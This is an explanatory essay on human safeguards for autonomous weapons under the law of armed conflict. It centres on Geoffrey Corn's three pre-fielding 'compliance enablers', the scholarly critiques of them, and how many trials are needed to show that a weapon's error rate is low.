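# LOAC compliance enablers: human safeguards for autonomous weapons under the law of armed conflict

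## What does the law require of an attack, and what makes a weapon autonomous?

The law of armed conflict (LOAC), also called international humanitarian law, is the international rules on how states and armed groups may fight. It binds both sides of a war, whichever started it. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons under a United Nations arms convention since 2013. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that after ten years of talks nobody disputed that the use of these weapons must comply with LOAC. There is much less agreement on how people can ensure that it does.

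In a 2016 book chapter, the American military lawyer Geoffrey Corn argued that nobody should field an autonomous weapon without high confidence that it will comply with the law. He proposed three measures, or "compliance enablers", to produce that confidence before the weapon is fielded. Other proposals rely on the programmers who write the weapon's software, the commander who launches it, or an operator who watches it and can call it off. All of these proposals must be judged against the same few rules.

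### The rules for an attack

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Separately from the rules on attacks, Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The Protocol defines an "attack" as any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, so the term covers a battery that only returns fire.

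The first rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective when it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage at the time. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may not be targeted either. Shelling an enemy artillery battery satisfies this rule, but shelling a village to frighten its inhabitants violates it. Shelling a whole town because it contains two separate ammunition depots also violates the rule, and is called an indiscriminate attack.

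An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Bombing a single supply truck on an empty road raises no proportionality problem, but bombing it beside a full apartment block is unlawful if the bomb is likely to bring the block down. If the target were instead a headquarters directing a major offensive, the military advantage would be far larger and the attack might be lawful. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so unforeseeable harm does not make a strike disproportionate, and a strike that should have been expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if that harm does not occur.

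Article 57 sets out precautions, which govern how an attack is planned and carried out. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the harm looks excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit and, where several targets would bring a similar advantage, choose the one least dangerous to civilians. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an arms workshop on a street of shops, and she has a drone overhead and time to wait. If she watches the building, waits for the shops to close and uses a small bomb, she complies with the article. A commander with the same drone and the same time who relies on an old map and bombs at noon breaches it, even if the workshop turns out to be full of weapons.

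### When the attacker is unsure

Attackers often do not know what they are looking at. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar but narrower presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. A soldier who sees a figure on a roof through haze, holding something long, may not open fire merely because it might be a rifle.

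Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt or covers how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. An attacker who is sure of the target but unsure how many people are sheltering in a cellar has no presumption to apply, and must rely on the precautions in Article 57 and an honest estimate.

An attacker's information about a target can also change after an attack has been planned or begun. Article 57(2)(b) therefore requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees a school bus stop on the bridge she is about to bomb must reconsider the attack, and usually break it off. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia adds in *IHL principle of precautions in attack* that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates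 of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

The treaty places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it doesn't specify who must cancel an attack or to whom the mistake must become apparent. This gap hardly matters when a pilot is in the cockpit. But when a weapon is flying alone and out of radio contact, there may be no person who could notice the mistake.

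### States outside the Protocol

By April 2010, 169 states had accepted the Protocol, according to the official edition published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States signed it but never ratified it. Customary law fills much of the gap. These are rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as legally binding, and they apply to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. According to the ICRC's casebook, customary law has rules on conducting hostilities that parallel the Protocol's, and they apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Bruun and colleagues match each of the main duties to numbered rules of customary law, including Rules 1 and 7 for distinction, Rule 14 for proportionality, and Rules 15 to 19 for precautions, which include the duty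 to cancel or suspend an attack.

Agreement is weaker on the rule of doubt. When the US Department of Defense first issued its Law of War Manual in 2015, it quoted both of the Protocol's articles on doubt but denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status, according to a post in the Articles of War series *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The Department reasoned that such a presumption would demand more certainty than combat allows. It still barred attacking civilians because of "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about their status, as another post in the series notes.

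On July 31, 2023, the Department of Defense reversed its position. According to a press release quoted by The Debrief, the new manual describes a "legal duty to presume" that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The department also added a section on verifying targets and insisted that commanders may still act quickly on a good-faith assessment of what they know at the time.

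The revision brings American guidance much closer to the Protocol, but one state's manual cannot settle customary law for other states. A lawyer who had worked under the earlier guidance objected in Articles of War that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that an adviser must now tell a commander to presume civilian status without being able to say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. This problem is harder to avoid with autonomous weapons. A human adviser can work with a vague threshold, but a programmer who has to make a weapon hold its fire in cases of doubt must choose a threshold that the law doesn't specify.

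### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, noted in March 2026 that states have no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. The working definitions in common use are nevertheless similar. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, use almost the same wording. They leave out "lethal", which diplomats often add, because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and it can do harm without killing.

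Under these definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it, rather than a person, picks the target, regardless of how sophisticated it is. A fairly simple weapon from the 1990s can therefore qualify, while a new drone with extensive AI may not.

Broadly, before launch, someone loads a target profile, a set of signs that the weapon's sensors can recognise, such as a type of radar signal or the outline of a vehicle. After launch, the weapon attacks when something in its surroundings matches the profile. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, this lets the user decide to use force further in advance than with older weapons, based on assumptions about conditions at the time of the attack. It also means that the user will not necessarily know which target the weapon will hit, or where and when.

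Human involvement comes in three degrees. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and the machine helps to find, follow or hit it. People in the field call this having a person "in the loop". The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air before it dives into a target and explodes. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators of its earlier versions largely flew it themselves and gave up control only for the final dive. Its guidance could keep following the chosen target even if the radio link failed. A weapon used this way is not autonomous, because a person chose the target.

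Under the Pentagon's definition, an operator can select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class, such as one model of tank, is too broad. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still carrying out a human choice or making their own.

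A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator "on the loop" watches and can stop it. The Pentagon's definition requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones in these terms. They can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission unaided. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still decides whether to engage each target the drone finds. If so, the military is using a weapon capable of autonomy as a semi-autonomous one, and a change of procedure could let it operate autonomously.

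Some weapons operate without supervision. The Israeli Harpy could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters without an operator's help as early as the 1990s. Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence. It can reportedly use AI to find, choose and strike targets where jamming has cut off radio control.

Outsiders often cannot tell which group a weapon belongs to, because that depends on how its users set it up for a particular attack. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

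The American categories may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed the Pentagon to update its policy within 90 days. The paper argues that the definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike.

### Why context is the difficulty

A weapon might recognise its targets only by their radar signals. If an attacker sends it over an empty desert where the enemy has set up air defences, almost anything that matches the target profile will be a military objective, and no civilians will be nearby. The attack will very likely satisfy distinction and proportionality, even though the weapon does not assess either. If the attacker sends the same weapon over a city, the transmitter may be on the roof of an apartment block. The sensor can identify the signal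 correctly without detecting the families underneath or how much this radar matters to the battle that day. If residents move into the building after launch, the weapon's data will not change.

The law does not forbid people to use machines for part of this work. Bruun and colleagues found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to inform and carry out the judgments LOAC requires, within limits that remain in dispute. One reason for a limit, raised at a 2022 SIPRI workshop with 27 legal experts, is that some rules require judgments in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. The clearest example is judging whether civilian harm would be "excessive". A sensor can help count the people near a target, but the value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan and on recent events.

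Experts disagree even about how distinction applies to a weapon that selects targets by matching them to a profile. The Protocol bans weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a "specific military objective". Some experts accept a class of targets as specific enough, while others require one particular target, which would leave very little room for weapons that choose among many. Boulanin and colleagues trace much of the wider disagreement to two views of LOAC. On the first, the law regulates only the expected and actual effects of an attack, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the effects are lawful. On the second, the law also requires humans to make certain judgments.

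On either view, a claim that a weapon "complies with the law" is incomplete unless it includes where, when and against what someone intends to use it. Good results in the desert are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in a city. There, a person has to make the judgments that the sensor cannot, either before launch or while the weapon is in the air, or the attack will go ahead without those judgments.

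## What are Corn's three compliance enablers?

Geoffrey Corn wants people to make those judgments before launch, and as many as possible before any military unit receives the weapon. He posted a working draft of the idea online in 2014 and set out the full scheme in *Autonomous weapons systems* (Corn, 2016), a chapter in an academic book on the law and ethics of such weapons.

Corn offers this approach as an alternative to a ban. He thinks a ban would fail because arms companies expect large profits from autonomous weapons, political leaders want fewer casualties among their own troops, and both leaders and commanders want to deal with threats early. He also fears that soldiers would stop taking the law seriously if it forbade a weapon that could comply with the rules and win battles. But he warns generals that an autonomous weapon's value is "illusory", however attractive it looks, unless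 it can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

### The soldier as an autonomous system

Corn starts with the ordinary soldier, who chooses targets and decides whether to fire without anyone approving each shot. In that sense, Corn writes, soldiers "are, and have always been, 'autonomous' weapons systems". Training cannot guarantee that they will obey the law. Corn's example of a soldier with a hidden defect is Robert Bales, the US Army staff sergeant who committed a massacre in Kandahar in 2012. Armies still send soldiers into battle, and nobody considers this unlawful in itself.

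On Corn's account, the law accepts this risk because of training and responsible command. Basic training teaches soldiers discipline, which includes holding fire when ordered, even if their instinct is to shoot. Unit commanders then continue the training, set the tone and punish misconduct, and can be held criminally responsible if they neglect these duties. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I defines armed forces as groups under a responsible command, with a disciplinary system that enforces the law. Corn takes this as evidence that the law gives the right to fight only to people whose judgment an organisation can manage. Training and responsible command produce what he calls compliance confidence, which is how sure those who field a soldier or a weapon can be that it will act within the law.

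A commander can't shape a machine in the same way, because she can't reprimand it or set it an example. Corn compares the machine to a replacement soldier who goes straight from basic training into combat, so his new commander has to rely on what his instructors taught him. Even that soldier starts to absorb the unit's attitudes on his first day, which the machine never will. The commander decides whether to launch the machine, but she has to take "on faith" how it will assess what it encounters.

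Corn concludes that keeping a truly autonomous weapon lawful depends mostly on the people who design, buy and review it. With most weapons, a legal review is only a preliminary step, because the user's later choices about when, where and how to fire matter more. He thinks those later choices matter much less with a truly autonomous weapon.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues that people who program and activate a weapon can think slowly and check their work, while soldiers and supervising operators decide under stress. He therefore prefers "meaningful human certification" before use to human control during it. Certification requires someone to establish that the weapon can do the job at least as well as soldiers could, and someone to choose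 a lawful target or class of targets for it. But a commander may well make that choice on the eve of the mission, long after procurement has ended. Corn gives the commander a smaller role, which two of his own examples suggest is too small.

### The mine and the ship's gun

An anti-personnel mine explodes when it senses weight or movement. Once soldiers have laid it, nobody decides whom it will kill, and Corn calls it "quintessentially autonomous". The Phalanx is a gun on American warships that shoots down incoming missiles without a human decision. Neither weapon can distinguish a civilian from a fighter, or a friend from an enemy.

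States have treated anti-personnel mines and the Phalanx very differently. Many joined the 1997 treaty that bans the mines, but when Corn wrote, he found no comparable alarm about the Phalanx. Most navies now use guns of this kind to intercept missiles, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025).

Corn attributes the difference to where the weapons are used. A mine lies in ground where a farmer, a child or a soldier from the army that laid it may later walk. The Phalanx reacts to fast objects flying low over the sea towards the ship, and almost nothing except an attacking missile behaves like that. Civilians will also rarely be close enough for the interception to hurt them. Because its users chose this setting, the gun does not need to make judgments about civilians.

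The United States had not joined the mine ban when Corn wrote. He describes how it defended keeping mines on the grounds that it restricted where troops could lay them and relied on "smart" mines that destroy themselves after a fairly short time. Self-destruction shortens the period in which a child might step on a mine, though it doesn't help the mine to recognise a child.

The contrast is good evidence for Corn's argument that nobody can judge a weapon's legality without knowing its intended use. It is harder to square with Corn's claim that commanders have little influence over whether a weapon's use is lawful. The Phalanx is acceptable largely because of where and when its crew switches it on, and the risk would be quite different if a captain left it active in a harbour under a busy flight path. The user of a simple weapon like this keeps a great deal of influence. Corn's claim fits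 a more advanced machine that moves through changing surroundings and assesses them on its own.

### The three enablers at work

One task Corn suggests for an autonomous weapon is to "identify and suppress enemy air defense capabilities". He doesn't develop the example, but it can illustrate all three of his measures. Suppose an air force wants a drone, much like the Israeli Harpy, that circles over the front and dives into the radars that guide enemy anti-aircraft missiles.

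First, before developers settle the design, the command that wants the weapon must define precisely what effect it wants, how the weapon should produce that effect, and what limits will apply to its use. Corn borrows the format from army orders, which give a unit a "task" and a "purpose". A unit's task might be to breach an obstacle, and its purpose to let friendly forces move through the gap. The drone's task would be to find and disable missile-guidance radars, and its purpose to let friendly aircraft cross the front. Its method would be to compare signals with a stored list and hit the antenna with a small warhead. The limits might restrict it to open country, away from towns and airports, and to the hours of a particular air operation.

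This produces a written statement of intended use, which the engineers and lawyers can work from. A vague statement would help them little. "Suppress air defences", for example, could cover an attack on a missile battery in a field or on a command post under an office block.

Corn believes human units also need preparation that matches their task. Commanders try not to send troops trained for high-intensity combat to keep the peace, because peacekeeping requires different judgments. He cites a news report from 2000 on an inquiry into abuses by American soldiers in Kosovo. The inquiry faulted their training.

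The state acts next, normally through the senior levels of its armed forces. It sets national compliance standards and builds them into development and procurement. No autonomous weapon may reach a unit without meeting these standards. Corn wants them to provide more confidence in the weapon than an army has in a trained soldier, because no commander will be able to complete the weapon's training later.

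Corn doesn't say what such a standard would look like for a particular weapon. For the radar-hunting drone, it could require trials in which civilian air-traffic and weather radars transmit alongside military ones, and set a maximum rate for confusing the two. It could also require the drone to stay inside its permitted area when the enemy jams its navigation.

Suppose the drone does well in open country but sometimes attacks an airport's radar. The developers can improve its recognition of signals, or the state can approve it only for areas far from airports. Corn allows for both remedies, writing that the compliance criteria ideally go into the system, and that otherwise field commanders learn from the analysis where they may and may not use it. If neither remedy works, the drone does not meet the standard.

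In the third measure, legal advisers review the weapon throughout development and finish before it is fielded, under the Article 36 duty to review new weapons. They advise the officer responsible for procurement on whether the weapon can carry out its stated task with "minimal risk of unacceptable error". Corn adds that they must understand the software well enough to question it, which would be difficult for most lawyers.

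The lawyer who reviews the drone would ask what it does if a radar crew switches off the transmitter during its dive. It might continue to the last known position, climb away, or look for another signal. She would also ask how recent the list of signals is and whether this enemy puts radars on the roofs of apartment blocks. She might approve the drone for open country but not for cities. She could hardly begin the review without the command's statement of intended use, because most weapons can be used lawfully in some circumstances.

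The choice of task also determines how difficult the other two measures will be. Another of Corn's examples, a weapon that would "close with and attack enemy ground forces in a populated area", would have to tell fighters from residents in an instant and recognise when a fighter is too badly wounded to keep fighting. Corn would not expect it to weigh civilian harm as elaborately as a headquarters staff does before a planned strike, because soldiers in close combat can't do that either. He holds the machine to the same rules as the soldier and asks only for more assurance that it will follow them.

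The radar-hunting drone needs few of these abilities as long as it stays within its limits. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that weapons that recognise equipment by its signature, if they work reliably, also make fairly predictable mistakes. An anti-tank weapon may attack large construction vehicles, for instance, so planners know that sending it near a building site is dangerous. A weapon that has to identify fighters by their clothing and behaviour is likely to make less predictable mistakes.

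### No one in the scheme can call off an attack

All three enablers are in place before the drone takes off. The command has written its statement, the state has applied its standards and the lawyers have given their opinion. None of these people intervenes during the attack, and none will know if a family takes shelter beside the radar while the drone is circling. The scheme protects the family only if someone foresaw that kind of case and gave the weapon a limit or function to deal with it.

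Human intervention appears once in Corn's account of the enablers. His example of national standards is the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, which he says requires a design that lets a person step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. But the person who would step in is not one of the three enablers, and Corn expects that once the "truly autonomous" weapons that most concern him are in action, nobody will be guiding their judgment.

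Corn says that a weapon that falls short of the standard "must not be fielded". The same applies if nobody can verify a developer's assurance that the weapon meets the standard. He compares fielding such a weapon to sending out a soldier so poorly trained that nobody could have any confidence in him. This is a demanding rule. A commander under attack might reasonably use an imperfect weapon if it is the only one she has, but under Corn's scheme she would never have received it.

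The rule also depends on someone being willing to reject a weapon, perhaps after the state has spent years and a great deal of money on it. Corn tries to strengthen that willingness through what he calls procurement responsibility, which makes the official who approves a weapon accountable for foreseeable failures to comply with the law. But he offers no method for showing that a weapon meets the standard. He calls this "a complex question" and leaves it outside the scope of his chapter, although all three enablers rely on an answer.

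### Is a weapon enough like a soldier?

Corn uses the soldier to explain why the law tolerates risk and to measure how much risk to tolerate in a machine. Critics have attacked both the explanation and the measure.

Heller doubts that training gives soldiers the judgment Corn credits them with. He cites a 1993 experiment in which naval air defence officers watched simulated aircraft approach their ship and judged the threat from radar emissions, flight schedules, radio replies and changes in height and speed. They gave more weight to information that supported their conclusion, and they ignored differences in how reliable their sources were. Experienced officers had the same biases as trainees. In another study that Heller cites, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. When the researchers made them anxious, their rate of wrong decisions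 almost doubled, to nearly 20%.

These results are less damaging to Corn than they appear. They concern perception and reasoning under pressure, while much of his confidence in soldiers comes from their discipline and obedience, which neither experiment measured. They also give him a reason to welcome machines, which feel no anxiety. But they do undermine the idea that armies know how reliable their soldiers are. Corn himself calls it a "presumption" that soldiers will use their judgment lawfully.

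Marta Bo, a legal scholar who has replied to Heller, asks in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) how anyone can compare machine and human targeting errors when statistics on the human ones are lacking. Heller does cite an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. But a share of deaths doesn't show how often soldiers get a decision wrong, and a "better than a soldier" standard would need that error rate.

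Bo also objects that the comparison treats the machine as if it worked alone. Programmers set its parameters, workers label its training data, and officers act on its output. If an analyst puts a civilian radar on the radar-hunting drone's target list, the error is human, even if everyone later attributes it to the drone. This criticism weakens Corn's comparison more than his scheme, because the enablers are duties for people, and a good review would examine how the analyst compiled the list.

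Another objection is that soldiers can show compassion beyond their legal duties. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, point out that the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, so a soldier may spare an exhausted enemy conscript whom he could lawfully shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky would therefore oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons followed the rules better than people do. Heller replies that the law does not require such compassion, and that soldiers have little opportunity to show it when they fire a rocket at a target 50 miles away.

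Corn partly answers the objection. He wants an autonomous weapon to be able to offer an enemy the chance to surrender when the commander's mission calls for it. But the commander has to order this restraint in advance, so the conscript survives only if she anticipated a case like his. The loss matters less when the target is equipment, although some equipment, such as a radar, has a crew.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, rejects the choice between weapon and soldier. Crootof (2018) considers comparisons with weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and finds that all of them fail. Her summary in Just Security, *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, explains that the choice of comparison largely determines whether autonomous weapons are considered lawful. The law regulates weapons through their design and soldiers through training and accountability. If an autonomous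 weapon is a weapon, it is lawful as a class, because people can use it in ways that respect distinction. If it is a combatant, it cannot reliably act lawfully, because it could not tell lawful from unlawful targets when she wrote.

Corn takes his standard from the soldier and his review procedure from the law of weapons. That combination is defensible, but it works best for a single machine with clear boundaries. Crootof mentions a US Navy project that can launch up to 30 small drones that communicate with one another in flight. Each part of such a network might pass a legal review while the whole behaves in ways that nobody reviewed. If the radar-hunting drone took its targets from other drones, a reviewer who thought of it as a soldier relying on his own sight could miss an error that spreads from drone to drone. Corn's enablers can address this problem only if the command's original statement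 covers the entire network.

### Anderson's objection that such machines are far off

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, responded to the 2014 draft within weeks and agreed with much of it. Anderson (2014), in *Readings*, accepted that people need more confidence in an autonomous weapon than in a soldier, and that they would have to establish it by examining the weapon's design. His reservation was about accountability. He thought Corn's answers suited machines "advanced far beyond" those then in prospect, and he did not expect the technology to develop that way.

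Corn and Anderson were partly talking about different things. Corn's chapter describes autonomous weapons as those able to use artificial intelligence "to replicate human cognitive reasoning", and far fewer weapons meet that description than meet the usual definition. The Harpy, for example, is autonomous in the usual sense but does not reason like a soldier. Corn moves between the two meanings when he calls the landmine autonomous. He also concedes much of Anderson's point when he writes that truly autonomous weapons did not seem likely to be available in the foreseeable future.

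Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, made the same observation early in the debate. He wrote that no country was contemplating machines that would hunt the enemy without limits on the area or the type of target. Some recent purchases still fit that picture. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Its job is closer to the Phalanx's than to an infantry soldier's.

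However, more general machines are no longer purely theoretical. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that it would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. It added that such weapons might eventually prove critical for national defence. Its refusal resembles Corn's rule against fielding a weapon that falls short, though here a supplier, rather than the state, has applied it.

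The best reply to Anderson comes from his own article, which notes that commanders always depend on information and equipment they cannot check themselves. A pilot who fires a missile over the horizon trusts the coordinates, and a crew below decks trusts its instruments. Someone therefore has to check the design beforehand, whether or not the machine reasons like a person. The radar-hunting drone needs a defined task, a standard and a review as much as a robot infantryman would. Corn's claim that field commanders will have little influence does depend on the machines being advanced, because commanders still choose where and when to use a simple weapon, as the Phalanx shows.

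### Gary Corn's objection to treating AI as a person

Gary Corn, a former US Army lawyer who teaches at American University, is a different person from Geoffrey Corn. In his 2024 article *De-anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, Gary Corn argued that describing AI in human terms "corrupts rational conversations" about what it can do. He regards AI as a computational tool that speeds up things people already do, such as identifying targets. His article does not discuss Geoffrey Corn's chapter, but it directly challenges any argument that begins by comparing a weapon to a soldier.

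He reasons that no weapon is infallible and the law has never required one to be. The law judges people by whether their decisions were reasonable, so it does not punish them for harm they could not have foreseen. He thinks the same approach should apply to AI, so if officials accepted a certain risk of error during procurement and review, it would be wrong to blame the soldier or commander who later used the weapon as approved. Heller shares his view of the machine but draws more radical conclusions from it. Heller argues that autonomous weapons do not "decide" anything because they only carry out targeting rules that people have given them.

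Geoffrey Corn's language is open to this criticism. He writes of a weapon's "cognitive judgment" and wants lawyers to understand the software at its "heart and mind". A reviewer who took these phrases literally might ask whether the radar-hunting drone has good judgment, when it would be more useful to ask how often it mistakes a weather radar for a missile radar, and under what conditions.

The comparison works without that language, though. Geoffrey Corn states in a footnote that an autonomous weapon, unlike a human, is a piece of equipment that an enemy may capture and then use or destroy. Elsewhere he denies that people and technology are interchangeable. He needs the comparison with a soldier only to measure acceptable risk and to identify who can influence the weapon's behaviour. An airline can similarly compare an autopilot's safety record with a human pilot's without thinking that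 the autopilot is a person.

Calling the weapon a tool can also mislead. Crootof argues that the term plays down some systems' ability to act independently and sometimes unpredictably. Gary Corn acknowledges that systems which learn may develop new behaviour after fielding, and he accepts that a failure to monitor them should count when a court asks whether a violation was foreseeable. An ordinary artillery shell needs no such monitoring because it does not learn.

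## How much confidence is enough, and how can it be shown before a weapon is fielded?

Geoffrey Corn argued that the compliance standard for autonomous weapons should require more confidence in the machine than in a trained soldier. He left open how a state could show that a weapon meets this standard.

### Why ask for more than a soldier can offer?

Corn gives two reasons. One is that a human flaw like Robert Bales's can stay hidden until it leads to a crime, whereas Corn thinks experts can examine software much more thoroughly. The other is that a field commander cannot correct the machine, so all the assurance has to come before delivery.

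The first reason explains why stronger proof might be possible, and the second explains why a state needs it. If the first is wrong, the second still holds, so the state needs proof it may be unable to get. Corn accepts that without this proof, the weapon stays out of service.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two American military lawyers, had taken what looks like the opposite position in *Out of the Loop*. They argued that autonomous weapons cannot legally be held to a higher standard than human-operated ones. They were answering campaigners who wanted a ban partly because an enemy could fool such weapons by hiding his arms. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that fighters have posed as civilians for centuries, and nobody has declared human-operated weapons unlawful merely because the trick sometimes works. They hold both people and machines to a standard of reasonableness and do not require perfection.

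The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Schmitt and Thurnher were describing what the law requires, while Corn was describing what officials should insist on before buying a weapon. A state may always set itself a stricter standard than the law does. Armies already do this with rules of engagement, the orders that restrict when troops may fire. Schmitt and Thurnher even expect the limits programmed into autonomous weapons to be strict, if only because no person is in the loop.

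Schmitt and Thurnher also apply the duty to choose the weapon least harmful to civilians. A commander may not use an autonomous weapon if she expects it to harm more civilians than an available human-controlled weapon would, provided the alternative is as likely to succeed and poses no significant risk to its operator. But if the autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians, delaying its use to collect more test evidence exposes civilians to greater harm. Schmitt and Thurnher use this argument against a ban, but it is also a reason not to set Corn's standard of proof impossibly high.

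### Same conduct, stronger proof

Corn wants more confidence in the weapon than in the soldier, yet when he discusses proportionality he sees "no reason to demand more" from the weapon. These statements seem contradictory, and the best way to reconcile them is to separate how the weapon must behave from how sure people must be that it will.

A state can require stronger proof of a machine's conduct without requiring better conduct. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 1% of the civilian objects they come across. The state could hold a machine to the same 1% rate but insist on being 99% sure that the machine meets it, when it would accept much weaker evidence about a soldier. It would be requiring better conduct only if it lowered the permitted error rate, for example to 0.1%.

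This reading fits most of what Corn wrote, but he also says the weapon should perform at least as well as "the best-trained soldier". That is a standard of conduct, and it is higher than the one armies set for ordinary troops.

The reading works least well for proportionality, the subject on which Corn made the remark. Testers can score a test only if they know the right answer. They know which transmitters belong to an airport, so they can count how often a radar-hunting drone attacks one. But they have no agreed answer to whether three civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying one radar, because reasonable commanders may disagree. They can test whether the drone stays within a limit on civilian harm set by a person, but not whether that limit is right. They could also give the same cases to a panel of experienced commanders and count how often the drone's choice falls outside the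 range of their answers. This would be a useful measure of agreement with commanders, but that isn't quite the same as compliance with the law.

The law also doesn't specify how much proof is enough. Bruun and colleagues found that users must be able to reasonably foresee and limit what a weapon will do, but that states disagree about the standard of knowledge this requires. Corn suggests a sliding scale, on which the level of confidence determines how much lethal force the state allows the weapon to use. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which Schmitt and Thurnher reproduce, similarly called for testing to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended attack. Under that standard, a drone that only jams a radar would need less proof than one that carries a warhead, though officials are left to decide how much less.

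### How many tests does it take?

Once officials choose a number, the basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose an air force wants to know how often its radar-hunting drone would attack a civilian radar. In each trial, testers put the drone within reach of a civilian radar, and it attacks with probability *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of no attacks in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The testers want to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*. They therefore need enough trials that a drone with a failure rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

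(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For a failure rate of 1%, this is 299 trials without a mistake, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a quick approximation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
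| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The table shows that going from 95% to 99% confidence in the same failure rate takes about 50% more trials, while demonstrating a failure rate one-tenth as high at the same confidence level takes ten times as many. If Corn wants only stronger proof, meeting his demand takes fairly few extra trials, but the number rises quickly if the demand is for much better conduct.

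The 95% is the test's chance of catching a design that fails 1% of the time, not the chance that a particular drone is good enough. If testers put many such designs through 299 trials each, about one in twenty would pass by luck. A better design can also fail the test by chance. A drone that errs once in a thousand encounters has about one chance in four of making a mistake in 299 trials. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure, but they then need 473 trials to support the same claim about a 1% rate.

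Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. If the air force launches 200 drones and each passes five civilian radars, there will be 1,000 encounters. It should expect ten attacks on civilian radars at a failure rate of 1%, and one at 0.1%. But if every trial needs a real flight and ten can be flown a day, 2,995 trials will take 300 days. Simulation is much faster, though its results are only as good as the simulated radars, weather and jamming.

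### Tests that do not resemble the war

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the encounters the weapon will have in use. Tests can easily violate both assumptions. If testers play the same recorded signal to the same software 299 times, they will normally get the same response every time and learn about as much as they would from playing it once. They need to test the weapon against different radars, approached from different angles, in different weather.

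Even then, the result holds only for the mix of conditions tested. Suppose only ten of the 299 trials took place under heavy jamming, and the drone passed them all. Ten perfect trials rule out only failure rates above about 26%. A drone that attacked one civilian radar in five under jamming would still have about a one-in-ten chance of passing all ten. An air force that expects jamming everywhere therefore could not rely on the result from all 299 trials.

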